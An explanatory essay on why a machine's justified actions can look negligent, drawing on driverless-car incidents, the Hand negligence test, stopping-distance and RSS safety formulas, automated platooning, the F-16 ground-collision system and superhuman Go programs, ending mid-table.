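# When a machine's justified action looks negligent

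## What makes an action negligent, and how a careful one can look careless

Apparent negligence is conduct that an observer takes for carelessness, whether or not it was careless. People often misjudge one another in this way, but the mistake is easier to make about a machine. A machine that senses more than a person, reacts sooner or works out consequences further ahead can safely do some things that would be rash for a person, and an onlooker who judges it by human limits will call it negligent. Someone who has heard that the machine is better than any human may make the opposite mistake and excuse a real blunder. Most of the measured cases involve driverless cars, but the same problem comes up in aviation, board games and medicine, and with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

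In October 2025 the actress Mikayla Petrilla posted a seven-second video of her ride through Los Angeles in a Waymo, a driverless taxi. The car approaches a yellow light without slowing down, and the light turns red while the car is crossing. "You just ran the light!" she shouts. Viewers disagreed about it, as InsideEVs reported in *Woman Orders A Self-Driving Waymo In Los Angeles*. Some thought the car should have slowed down whatever the law allowed, while another pointed out that braking abruptly is dangerous when someone is close behind. *You just ran the light!*, in The Daily Dot, called the clip unambiguous because the light changed while the car was "pretty far out", with plenty of time to stop. A commenter on a repost, *Waymo taxi terrifies passengers after running red light*, was just as sure that the car "would not have stopped in time".

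A yellow light in California only warns a driver that red is coming, under *Vehicle Code section 21452*. At a red light the driver must stop at the limit line or, where there is none, before the crosswalk or the intersection, according to the article *Offenses Relating To Traffic Devices* in the California Vehicle Code (2007). The legal question is therefore where the car was when the light turned red. The advice in the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* is stricter. Drivers should stop at a yellow light if they can do so safely, and otherwise cross with caution.

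Whether the car could have stopped safely depends on its speed, its distance from the line when the yellow appeared, how hard it could brake and what was behind it, none of which can be determined from the clip. Yan, Radwan and colleagues (2005), in *Driver Behavior During Yellow Change Interval*, use the standard formula, in which stopping distance is speed times reaction time plus the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 30 mph, with a one-second reaction and braking at 10 feet per second squared, a car needs about 141 feet. There may also be a stretch of road, which traffic engineers call the dilemma zone, where a driver can neither stop comfortably nor clear the intersection before the red. *Dilemma Zone Warning System* (2022) credits the first model of it to Gazis, Herman and Maradudin in 1960. If the Waymo had quick reflexes, they count partly against it, because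 a car that reacts sooner can stop in a shorter distance.

Human drivers don't provide a clear standard for this decision either. Yan and colleagues tested 42 drivers in a simulator. On approaches without the road marking under study, drivers who had room to stop but could not safely cross went ahead 10.6% of the time. Drivers who could safely cross but had no room for a safe stop braked 24.3% of the time, so the error that looks cautious was more common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, grade driverless software on the same choice. They count driving on as normal when the car is less than 4.8 seconds from the stop line, and stopping as normal when it is at least 0.83 seconds away, so either choice would pass between those limits.

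### Negligence, recklessness and justified risk

From here on, negligence means taking less care than the situation required, whether or not harm follows. This is close to the definition in American civil law. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter of an open legal casebook, quotes the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, which defines acting negligently as failing to exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. The main factors are the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm and the burden of taking precautions.

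The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes recklessness from negligence by awareness. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it. Criminal negligence also requires a gross lapse, which civil negligence does not. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, stress that under this scheme the risk itself is the same for recklessness and negligence. Most continental European systems have only intent and negligence, and lawyers there have long argued over which of the two covers conscious risk-taking.

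It is hard to say what a car is aware of, but its software allows a rough comparison. Driving on after the planning software computed a high chance of collision resembles recklessness, while never detecting the pedestrian resembles negligence. This comparison describes the car's conduct but doesn't settle which person, if any, should answer for it. Giannini and Kwik worry that with machine-learning systems, the usual elements of negligence may not identify anyone as responsible.

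Taking a very large risk is not always negligent or reckless. A risk is justified if it was acceptable given what the actor knew and could do at the time, whatever happened afterwards. The chief drafter of the Model Penal Code gave the example of a surgeon who knows an operation will very likely kill the patient, but performs it because he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* reproduces the passage, along with the drafter's admission that no formula for the final judgement avoids begging the question, so somebody has to weigh the risk against its purpose and decide.

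The Model Penal Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence both refer to the circumstances known to the actor. Those circumstances include the diagnosis for a surgeon, and for a car they could include an object that its sensors detected but its passenger did not notice.

### The Hand test

The best-known attempt to spell out the weighing comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, in a harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges. Her attendant had left the evening before the accident. A tug's crew adjusted her lines, the lines failed, and she drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank.

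Was it careless to leave her unattended? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Failing to take the precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand added that the probability and the damage vary with place and time. The danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. He weighed this danger against the burden of staying aboard, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court deliberately held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight.

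Hand was thinking of how the probability of harm varies with place and weather, but it also varies with the actor. Suppose a vehicle passes a row of parked cars from which a child might run out. Slowing down would take ten more seconds and remove practically all of the risk. We can value the ten seconds at 50 cents and the injury at $5 million. (All the figures here are invented.) A driver with ordinary reactions has a 1 in 2 million chance of hitting a child on each pass, so the expected harm is $2.50. That is more than 50 cents, so keeping up speed is negligent. A machine that detects movement between the parked cars and brakes much sooner has a 1 in 20 million chance. Its expected harm is 25 cents, which is less than the cost of slowing down, so the machine is not negligent if it keeps its speed.

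Both vehicles did the same thing on the same street. An onlooker who uses his own probability in the calculation gets $2.50 for each of them, so he finds the machine negligent. The machine looks negligent here because he has used the right formula with the wrong *P*. Petrilla came close to this point when she wrote that it was "extremely unclear how sharp the reflexes of the car are", since the judgement depended on a probability she didn't have.

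Repeating the act millions of times across a fleet doesn't change the comparison, because the burden grows along with the harm. Over 20 million passes, the delays add up to $10 million and the expected harm to $5 million. With that many passes, even a tiny probability ends in an injured child, and the one collision will look to everybody like a car that should have slowed down. A more serious problem is that someone has to supply *P*. Hand offered his algebra tentatively and put no figures into it when he decided the case. For a driverless car, the party best placed to estimate the probability is usually a company with an interest in a low estimate.

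The test can also be stricter for a machine than for a person. Watching both sides and the rear at once is a heavy burden for a human driver but almost none for a car with sensors all round. Because *B* is smaller for the car, a lapse that we would excuse in the driver could be negligent in the car.

### Careful, careless, and the look of either

Observers of an incident tend to run three questions together. Was the risk acceptable beforehand? Did harm follow? Did the action look careful?

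Hand's judgement separates the first two. The attendant's absence was a lapse on the owner's part, but it did not cause the barge to break loose, because the men adjusting the lines would have ignored him even if he had been there. The owner could therefore recover all of the collision damage and had to bear only a share of the loss from the sinking. People who watch a crash separate these things less clearly. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), people gave clips of automated driving an average riskiness rating of 4.01 when the clip stopped 0.4 seconds before a minor accident and 4.61 when it showed the accident. Part of that rise may be reasonable, since a crash is some evidence that a crash was likely.

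How dangerous something looks may also differ from how dangerous it is. *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) makes this point about the risk that drivers feel in automated cars, and *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) gives the same caution about its own questionnaire on robots.

If we set the outcome aside, four combinations remain.

- It looks careless and is careless. A Waymo entered a busy Dallas intersection on a red light in May 2026 and threaded its way through moving traffic, as FOX 4 reported in *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. Nobody was hurt. The company said the light was heavily dimmed, which may explain the error but does not make the crossing careful.
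- It looks careless and is careful. A car keeps its speed past a parked van because its sensors have a clear view of the space behind the van, and the space is empty.
- It looks careful and is careless. A Waymo that had strayed onto a freeway near San Francisco in October 2025 stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. A little over two minutes later an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.
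- It looks careful and is careful. A car slows early and gently for someone stepping onto a crosswalk.

The freeway case comes from Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of 78 serious crashes over seven months. Stopping may have been the best move left by then, and the fault was arguably the routing error that put the car on a freeway it was not qualified to use. But the review found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always being too cautious, and the freeway stop fits that pattern.

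Bystanders and passengers see only how an action looks, so they can make two errors: condemning a careful act that looks careless, and accepting a careless one that looks careful. The second attracts less attention, because people rarely film a car for hanging back. Liu and colleagues' tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, show how serious that error could be. In simulation, Autoware passed six of 14 kinds of traffic situation. In most of those six it was too cautious, overreacting to cars that cut in and following other vehicles at needlessly long distances. A passenger who had seen only those situations might well have thought it a timid driver. Yet its estimated crash rate was about three per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times that of an average human driver. Autoware is a research platform, and we can't infer anything about Waymo from its crash rate, but the result does show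 that timid driving is poor evidence of safety.

Observers often judge an action by what they would have done themselves. Another passenger, in Motor1's *My Waymo Is Being Driven By Someone Real*, described her car driving through a yellow light that turned red while the car was in the middle of the intersection. She decided that it had not run the light. "I would do that," she said. This is a sensible check when the driver is another person with much the same eyes and reflexes. Traffic engineers rely on the same similarity. The Association for Psychological Science notes in *Experiments in the Dilemma Zone* that they have to account for the limits of human perception for signals to work safely. The comparison fails with a machine, whose perception and reflexes may be better or worse than a person's.

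### Three advantages that can justify an odd-looking act

A machine may have more information than the people watching it, as the car passing the parked van does. Extra information can also make a machine look too cautious, as when a car brakes hard for a cyclist nobody on board can see yet. In Hand's terms, the machine is acting on a better estimate of *P* than the onlooker has.

A machine may respond faster than a person, which lowers the probability of harm. It can act in the time a person would spend noticing the hazard and moving a foot to the brake. The gain is limited, since faster computing doesn't improve the tyres' grip on a wet road.

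A machine may also look careless because it calculates further ahead than the people watching it. A chess program, for example, may give up a piece for no visible return because it has followed the consequences well past the point where its opponent stopped looking. The machine is weighing more than the risk everyone can see, and its action may be the way to avoid a larger risk later.

These advantages differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Investigators can replay a sensor log to see whether the space behind the van was empty, and they can time a reaction. Checking a long calculation may require redoing it, which few people can do. Each advantage also matters only if the machine had it when it acted. A car whose view was blocked had no better information at that moment, however good its sensors usually are.

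## How faster sensing and reaction change what is safe

Gibson and Crooks (1938) set out an influential theory of safe driving in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*. They called the distance a car needs for an emergency stop its minimum stopping zone. As Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars and Humans Face Inevitable Collisions* summarises the theory, driving is safe while every potential hazard lies outside that zone, and becomes unsafe when the driver goes so fast, or steers so erratically, that the car could not stop in time.

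The size of the zone depends on the driver as well as the car. A car keeps moving throughout the response time, the delay between a hazard becoming detectable and the driver starting to react. A gap that is safe for a driver who reacts quickly may therefore be dangerous for one who reacts slowly in an identical car at the same speed.

### Stopping distance

The stopping-distance formula from the yellow-light example adds two distances. A car at speed *v* covers *vt* during a response time *t*. It then brakes at a steady rate *b* for *v*/*b* seconds, at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*b*). The total is

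*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*).

*Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* explains that highway designers add the same two distances to decide how far ahead a driver must be able to see. They use a human response time, so a road's bends and crests already allow for human reflexes.

A person who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop from 10 m/s (22 mph). A machine that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes equally hard needs about 10 metres. At 30 m/s (67 mph), the person needs 120 metres and the machine 81. The faster response shortens the stopping distance by more than half in town but only by a third on the freeway, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. These response times and the braking rate are round, illustrative figures, and a real car's response time depends on how long its software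 takes to recognise what the sensors have picked up.

Faster sensing and reaction matter even when the car can't stop in time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would travel 15 metres before braking, so the car would hit the pedestrian at full speed. A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds would start braking after 2 metres and slow to 2 m/s by the time it reached the pedestrian. The figures published after the Santa Monica robotaxi collision of January 2026 are based on this kind of comparison.

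A machine with quick reactions isn't necessarily safer, because the gain can go into speed instead. Gibson and Crooks made this point about brakes in a footnote. Better brakes shrink the stopping zone, but the driver soon learns the new zone and allows only the same relative margin as before. In our example, the machine could drive at 15.6 m/s and still stop within the 23 metres that the person needs at 10 m/s. An onlooker would see a car doing 35 mph on a street where he would do 22, and might well call it reckless. The car is as safe as he is by the stopping-distance test, but that test leaves out how bad a collision would be, and at the higher speed the car has about 2.4 times as much kinetic energy. Human drivers use up such gains by habit, whereas somebody has to choose a machine's speed and safety margin (the spare distance or time it keeps in case something goes wrong), and an outsider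 can in principle ask to see that choice.

### Following another car

A car ahead also needs some distance to stop, so a driver can follow it more closely than she could approach a wall. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) worked out how closely in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules that engineers can check mathematically. Nobody could drive while allowing for everything other people might do, so the model limits what a careful driver has to expect of them.

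On a single lane, she has to expect the car ahead to brake suddenly and hard while her own car is speeding up. If her speed is *v* and the speed of the car ahead is *u*, the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*),

or zero if that comes out negative. Here *t* is her response time and *a* is the most her car might accelerate during it. After that she brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the car ahead brakes at a rate of at most *c*. The table works this out for two cars doing 30 m/s, with *a* at 2, *b* at 6 and *c* at 8 m/s².

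| Term | What it covers | Response in 1.5 s | Response in 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *vt* | Distance at the original speed before braking | 45.0 m | 6.0 m |
| ½*at*² | Extra distance because the car was speeding up | 2.3 m | 0.04 m |
| (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) | Braking distance from the speed it has then reached | 90.8 m | 77.0 m |
| −*u*²/(2*c*) | Distance the car ahead covers while stopping | −56.3 m | −56.3 m |
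| Total | Smallest safe gap | about 82 m | about 27 m |

At this speed, 82 metres is a gap of 2.7 seconds, and 27 metres is 0.9 seconds. Driving instructors commonly teach a gap of two or three seconds, so a machine that keeps the smaller gap will look like it is tailgating, even though it satisfies the same formula as the driver who stays 82 metres back.

Most of the remaining 27 metres is needed because the car ahead may brake at 8 m/s² while the follower manages only 6. Even with a response time of zero, the formula would require almost 19 metres. If the follower could count on both cars braking at 8 m/s², a response time of 0.2 seconds would require less than 8 metres. So once a machine reacts quickly, better information about brakes reduces the required distance far more than even faster reactions would.

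The follower usually doesn't have that information, so someone must choose a value for *c*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very high value makes driving extremely defensive. If the car ahead could stop dead, the quick machine would need 83 metres, slightly more than the slow driver needs under the ordinary assumption. They think regulators should set the values, since these determine what road users may assume about one another. They would also allow a robotic car a shorter response time and a higher value of *b* than a human driver, because it can usually brake more effectively. But *b* can't exceed the braking that the tyres' grip allows. Stanford researchers built a car that steers itself at the limit of its grip, and Popular Science's *Before self-driving cars can get safer, they need to push their limits* reports that its performance on the track was comparable to a human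 driver's.

RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes too small. The follower may keep accelerating at up to *a* during its response time, but must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. This provably prevents rear-end collisions, because the gap must shrink to the minimum before the cars can collide, and that minimum is just large enough for the required braking to work. The follower either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car ahead, and the same argument applies from there. The proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than *c*, for instance because it has hit something.

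Faster reaction also helps less when only one of the two drivers is quick. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying RSS, has a separate theorem for cars approaching each other in the same lane, where both have to brake. With the same acceleration and braking as before, two cars each travelling at 15 m/s towards each other need about 104 metres between them if both drivers respond in 1.5 seconds. Replacing one driver with the quick machine reduces this to 75 metres, and replacing both reduces it to 46. Likewise, when a machine brakes hard because it followed closely, the person behind it still reacts at human speed. Under RSS, that person would be responsible for a collision, but the machine's passengers would still get hit.

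### Cars a few metres apart

In August 1997 eight Buick LeSabres drove along a San Diego freeway under automatic control as a platoon, a group of cars travelling close together, with 6.5 metres between them. *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*, from the transport research programme California PATH, describes the demonstration, which PATH researchers designed to show how automation could relieve congestion. Each car measured the gap ahead by radar and received the speed and acceleration of other cars by radio 50 times a second. While cruising, the cars kept the gaps within 10 centimetres of the target. The tailgating startled some riders at first, but according to PATH most of them quickly grew comfortable.

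PATH's safety argument was that cars so close together can't hit each other very hard. Suppose the lead car brakes at a rate *c* and the follower, a gap *g* behind, has not yet braked. After a time *s* the difference in speed is *cs* and the gap has shrunk by ½*cs*². Setting ½*cs*² equal to *g* gives the time of contact, and the difference in speed at that moment is

impact speed = √(2*cg*).

If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², a gap of 1 metre gives an impact at 4 m/s and a gap of 4 metres gives one at 8 m/s. The larger gap makes the collision worse because the lead car has longer to slow down before the follower reaches it. The impact speed keeps rising with the gap until the follower has enough room to brake properly, so the most dangerous following distance is somewhere in the middle.

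The 6.5-metre gap in San Diego was too large for this argument to be enough, because a follower that never brakes would hit the car ahead at about 10 m/s (23 mph). The cars had to react in time, and reaction time is where a machine differs most from a person. At 30 m/s, the same gap would be reckless for a person who needs 1.5 seconds to react, because they would hit the car ahead before touching the brake. A machine that needs 0.2 seconds uses up only 6 metres of the gap and, if both cars brake equally hard, stops half a metre short.

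It isn't enough if the machine has weaker brakes than the lead car. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the machine at 6 m/s², they collide at a little over 5 m/s. With a 1-metre gap, they would collide at about 2.4 m/s. Neither gap would be allowed under RSS, which is meant to rule out collisions with the car ahead, whereas platooning allows some risk of a gentle collision.

PATH went further in its fact sheet and claimed that even extreme braking could not cause a serious impact. Godbole and Lygeros (2000) tested the idea within the same programme in *Safety and Throughput Analysis of Automated Highway Systems*. They calculated every collision that occurs before all the cars have stopped when a line of cars brakes in an emergency without coordinating. In platoons of two or three cars, most impacts were below 3 m/s, a safety threshold taken from earlier work. In platoons of five or seven,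 a substantial share were above it, and the San Diego platoon had eight cars.

The average impact was also more severe when the gaps within the platoon were wider, when the cars bounced off each other more, and when their brakes differed more. Communication delay made relatively little difference. This agrees with the RSS calculation, in which the danger beyond a certain point comes from unequal brakes rather than slow reactions. Earlier work had found that the cars could avoid colliding at all when they coordinated their braking, so the worst cases are those in which a fault prevents coordination.

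The formula for impact speed also assumes that the lead car is only braking. If the lead car runs into an overturned truck and slows at 80 m/s², a follower 1 metre behind hits it at almost 13 m/s. The formula doesn't cover what happens after contact, when a car may be knocked sideways into another lane. Godbole and Lygeros assumed perfect steering even during collisions. *Safety and Efficiency Trade-off Analysis for Automated Highway Systems* found that in many cases a vehicle failure would cause far more initial collisions in a platoon than among cars driving separately. If even a small fraction of these gentle collisions led to major ones, the platoon would be less safe.

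There may be little reason to take the risk. PATH expected platooning to let each lane carry about 4,300 vehicles per hour, compared with roughly 2,000 under human drivers. But Godbole and Lygeros found that platoons lose most of their capacity advantage over single automated cars if they keep far enough apart to stop a crash in one from spreading to the next. A lane of single cars that know their own braking ability and that of the car ahead could carry comparable traffic without any of these collisions.

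Road trials are too short to establish whether closer spacing is safe. Caltrans, California's transport department, reports that a platoon of three trucks covered 5,500 highway miles without incident, under an exemption from the state's minimum spacing of 100 feet. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a figure of about one fatal accident per 30 million miles for human drivers. The trial shows that the equipment works on ordinary days, but it provides almost no evidence about rare disasters.

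A platoon also needs a plan for faults. In San Diego, a car that lost its radio link would widen its gap to as much as 15 metres, but if the brakes or steering failed, the system would ask the driver to take over. A photograph in PATH's fact sheet shows one of its engineers reading a newspaper at nearly 40 mph. At a gap of 6.5 metres, he would have about 1.3 seconds to put down the newspaper and take over before hitting a car that was braking hard.

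### Pulling up at the last moment

In the cases so far, fast reactions let a machine go closer to a hazard. They also let the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) wait until almost the last moment to take control when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The delay could look like negligence to someone watching the altitude fall.

Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain why the delay is deliberate. Flying a working aircraft into the ground was the leading cause of death in US Air Force fighters, and neither extra training nor more experience had reduced it. Earlier systems warned the pilot, and the warning had to come early enough for a person to react. An aircraft descending at 150 m/s loses 300 metres in two seconds, so a warning that gives the pilot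 two seconds to react has to sound 300 metres higher than an automatic recovery would begin. Because fighter pilots may fly low on purpose, many warnings came when they were in no real danger, and they learned to ignore them. Other warnings went unnoticed because the pilot was overloaded, disoriented or unconscious.

Auto GCAS doesn't need to allow for the pilot's reaction time, so it can wait until it is too late for the pilot to avoid the crash. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and then pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It also searches a digital map of the terrain ahead, over an area shaped by the aircraft's speed, turn and angle of flight, and builds a ground profile from the highest points. If any part of the predicted path touches the profile, the system flies that maneuver and then quickly returns control to the pilot.

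The engineers gave the system three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Each rule on the list overrides those below it, and preventing collisions comes last. The system therefore stays inactive if a recovery might damage the aircraft or disrupt the mission. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* gives the example of a system that can't confirm which way up the aircraft is. It turns itself off because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground.

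*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* puts preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft, and its criteria for a nuisance come partly from a recovery system that the pilot triggers himself. Under this ordering, the system will sometimes not intervene before a crash it might have prevented. Anyone who looked only at that crash could reasonably think the system had failed. But a system that kept taking the controls during legitimate low flying would itself be dangerous, and pilots would have good reason to want it switched off.

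The system's record so far is good. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind. One of the pilots saved, call sign Ocho, had lost consciousness in 2016. Air Force Reserve Command describes his visit to the squadron that had tested the system, which had lost a pilot and a photographer in 2001 when their jet, not fitted with the system, flew into the ground. The laboratory helped to develop the system, so it has an interest in the result. Still, a count of saved aircraft is stronger evidence here than for most safety equipment, because the system takes control only when the aircraft has almost no time left to avoid the ground.

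Pilots did not welcome the system at once. Air Force Materiel Command quotes a general who saw the programme as a lesson in winning over "perhaps an unwilling customer". ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of slides published by a society of air safety investigators, treats the long delay in fielding the system as a case of distrust, but technical limits and cost also contributed. The version engineers first flew in the mid-1980s could detect only the ground directly below the aircraft. A better version flew on a standard F-16 in 1998, but Griffin and colleagues report that the hardware it needed was too expensive until the Air Force upgraded the fleet between 2000 and 2005.

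Pilots came to trust the system partly because of its design. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the team soon decided that it had to be "nuisance free". Test pilots' trust depended on this, on a recovery manoeuvre similar to what they would have flown themselves, and on training in which they could see the system work. After it entered service, Ho, Sadler and colleagues spent a year interviewing F-16 pilots about how far they trusted it (*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, 2017). News of rescues probably helped too. The first credited save was over Syria, and Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that researchers hoped for more stories like it. Pilots could judge the system by how often it interrupted them and whether their colleagues survived, without understanding its calculations.

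### Rolling through a stop sign

Scientific American's essay on Gibson and Crooks includes a thought experiment about stop signs. Stopping lets a human driver look around without having to steer at the same time. A driverless car can scan its whole surroundings in a fraction of a second, so perhaps it could cross safely without stopping or even slowing down. The essay adds that people nearby would find this alarming.

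At some junctions, faster sensing and reaction can make it safe for a self-driving car to cross without stopping. At a crossroads in flat, open country, for example, the car's sensors might reach 200 metres along the other road. Suppose the car rolls towards the line at 5 m/s, or 11 mph. A human driver at that speed needs almost 10 metres to stop, so she must decide whether to cross when she is still that far from the line. The machine needs about 3 metres, so it can keep checking for longer and still stop if something appears. From 3 metres out, it takes about four seconds to clear the junction, while a car 200 metres away doing 25 m/s takes eight seconds to arrive. If the sensors are working and the road is empty, the crossing is safe.

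However fast the machine scans, it can't detect what is behind a wall beside the approach. Suppose the wall ends 3 metres short of the lane in which traffic crosses, and its corner is 4 metres to the side of the car's sensor. When the sensor is 3 metres behind the corner, it can detect only the nearest 8 metres of the lane. At 1 metre behind the corner it can detect 16 metres, which a crossing car doing 15 m/s covers in about a second. If the sensor sits 2 metres behind the front bumper, the bumper is by then 2 metres from the lane. The car needs 3 metres to stop, so it can no longer stop before the lane. It has to creep forward, much as a person would, and one of the five rules behind RSS is accordingly "Be careful of areas with limited visibility".

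Even at the open junction, safety depends partly on what other people do. As the essay explains, a driver who sees a car arrive at a stop sign expects it to stop, look and then go. If it keeps rolling, she can't tell whether it has detected her. She may brake hard or swerve, and the driver behind may hit her. The machine should take that risk into account even if it would have missed her by a wide margin. Being predictable to other road users is itself a precaution. The law requires the stop even when the road is empty, which is one reason everyone expects it.

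The essay also notes that sensors can become blocked, malfunction or give contradictory information. It suggests that contradictory readings may have contributed to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck trailer that some of its sensors had probably missed. A fault is manageable if the car can recognise it. The cars in San Diego widened their gaps when they lost radio contact, and Auto GCAS turns itself off and leaves the flying to the pilot. A driverless car has no pilot to take over, but it could at least stop at every sign. An unrecognised fault is dangerous because a sensor that misses a cyclist may give the same reading as one facing an empty road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems capable of detecting any object, so that one can catch what the other misses.

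Hand's test gives a rough estimate of how reliable the car would have to be before it could skip the stop. Suppose stopping takes four seconds, and delay and injury cost the same as in the example of the parked cars, 5 cents a second and $5 million. The stop then costs 20 cents, so skipping it is reasonable only if doing so adds less than a 1 in 25 million chance of a serious injury, including the risk from hidden traffic, startled drivers and undetected faults. That would be very hard to demonstrate. If the added risk were exactly 1 in 25 million, a fleet could skip 25 million stops and still have a 37% chance of causing no serious injuries by doing so. A manufacturer would need far more crossings than that to show that the risk was low enough, and would have to expose people to the risk to measure it.

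## Choices that look like mistakes because the machine calculated further

Anyone who knows the speeds and braking rates can redo the calculation behind a short following distance in a few lines. A choice whose merit depends on what happens many steps later is much harder to check. In the board game Go, a player typically has around 250 legal moves, so there are about 4 billion possible sequences for the next four moves. A strong program examines a tiny fraction of these, chosen with a neural network whose evaluations nobody can reduce to a short formula. Observers can see the whole board, just as the program can, but they may still be unable to tell whether its move was brilliant or a serious mistake.

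### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Players traditionally avoid pressing a stone toward the edge from that far out, because the opponent gets solid territory along the edge.

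Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, at first thought the move odd and then kept calling it beautiful. Michael Redmond, commentating in English, called it "creative" and "unique". Lee took unusually long to reply. Fan later told Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

That number measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Plenty of terrible moves are just as unlikely. In fact, the low probability counted against move 37 in AlphaGo's search. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and it used those predictions to decide what to examine. At each step, a search of this kind explores the move with the highest value of

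*Q* + *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average result of the lines tried so far from that move, *P* is the predicted probability that a strong human would play it, *N* is the number of lines tried from the position, *n* is the number that began with this move, and *c* is a constant. Suppose the search has tried 10,000 lines, nearly all of them starting with a natural move that has a *P* of 0.3. The bonus for that move has shrunk to about 0.003*c*. An untried move with a *P* of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.01*c*, so the search will eventually try it if the two values of *Q* are close. It will keep trying that move only if the results are good. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that Move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low probability.

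The estimate could still have been wrong. AlphaGo won the game, but Lee resigned 174 moves later, after move 211, so the win doesn't prove that the estimate was right. An Younggil, another professional, called move 37 "rare and intriguing" but Lee's answer "exquisite", and thought that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. Later opinion is more favorable. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe the move as exceptionally strong, though several of them work or have worked at Google DeepMind.

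Judging a move by its looks can be misleading, as stronger programs' assessments of AlphaGo's games show. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*, the version that beat Fan played familiar openings and solid, conservative moves, some of which modern programs consider inefficient or unnecessary. Experts had found that play comfortably recognisable.

### A superhuman program that really did blunder

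KataGo shows that strange play from a superhuman program, unlike move 37, can be a serious mistake. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker loses to amateurs, yet it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting.

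The attacker steers the game until KataGo has built a large ring of connected stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's network misjudges how safe the ring is. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. An amateur who wondered why KataGo was doing nothing to save the stones would have noticed a real mistake, though a more deferential spectator might assume that KataGo had calculated something too deep to see.

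More calculation helps only a little. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many as before, and at that setting a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

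KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it won again after further training against the new version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others. The table combines its results with those of Wang and colleagues. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the attackers had different amounts of training and KataGo did different amounts of searching.

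| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |
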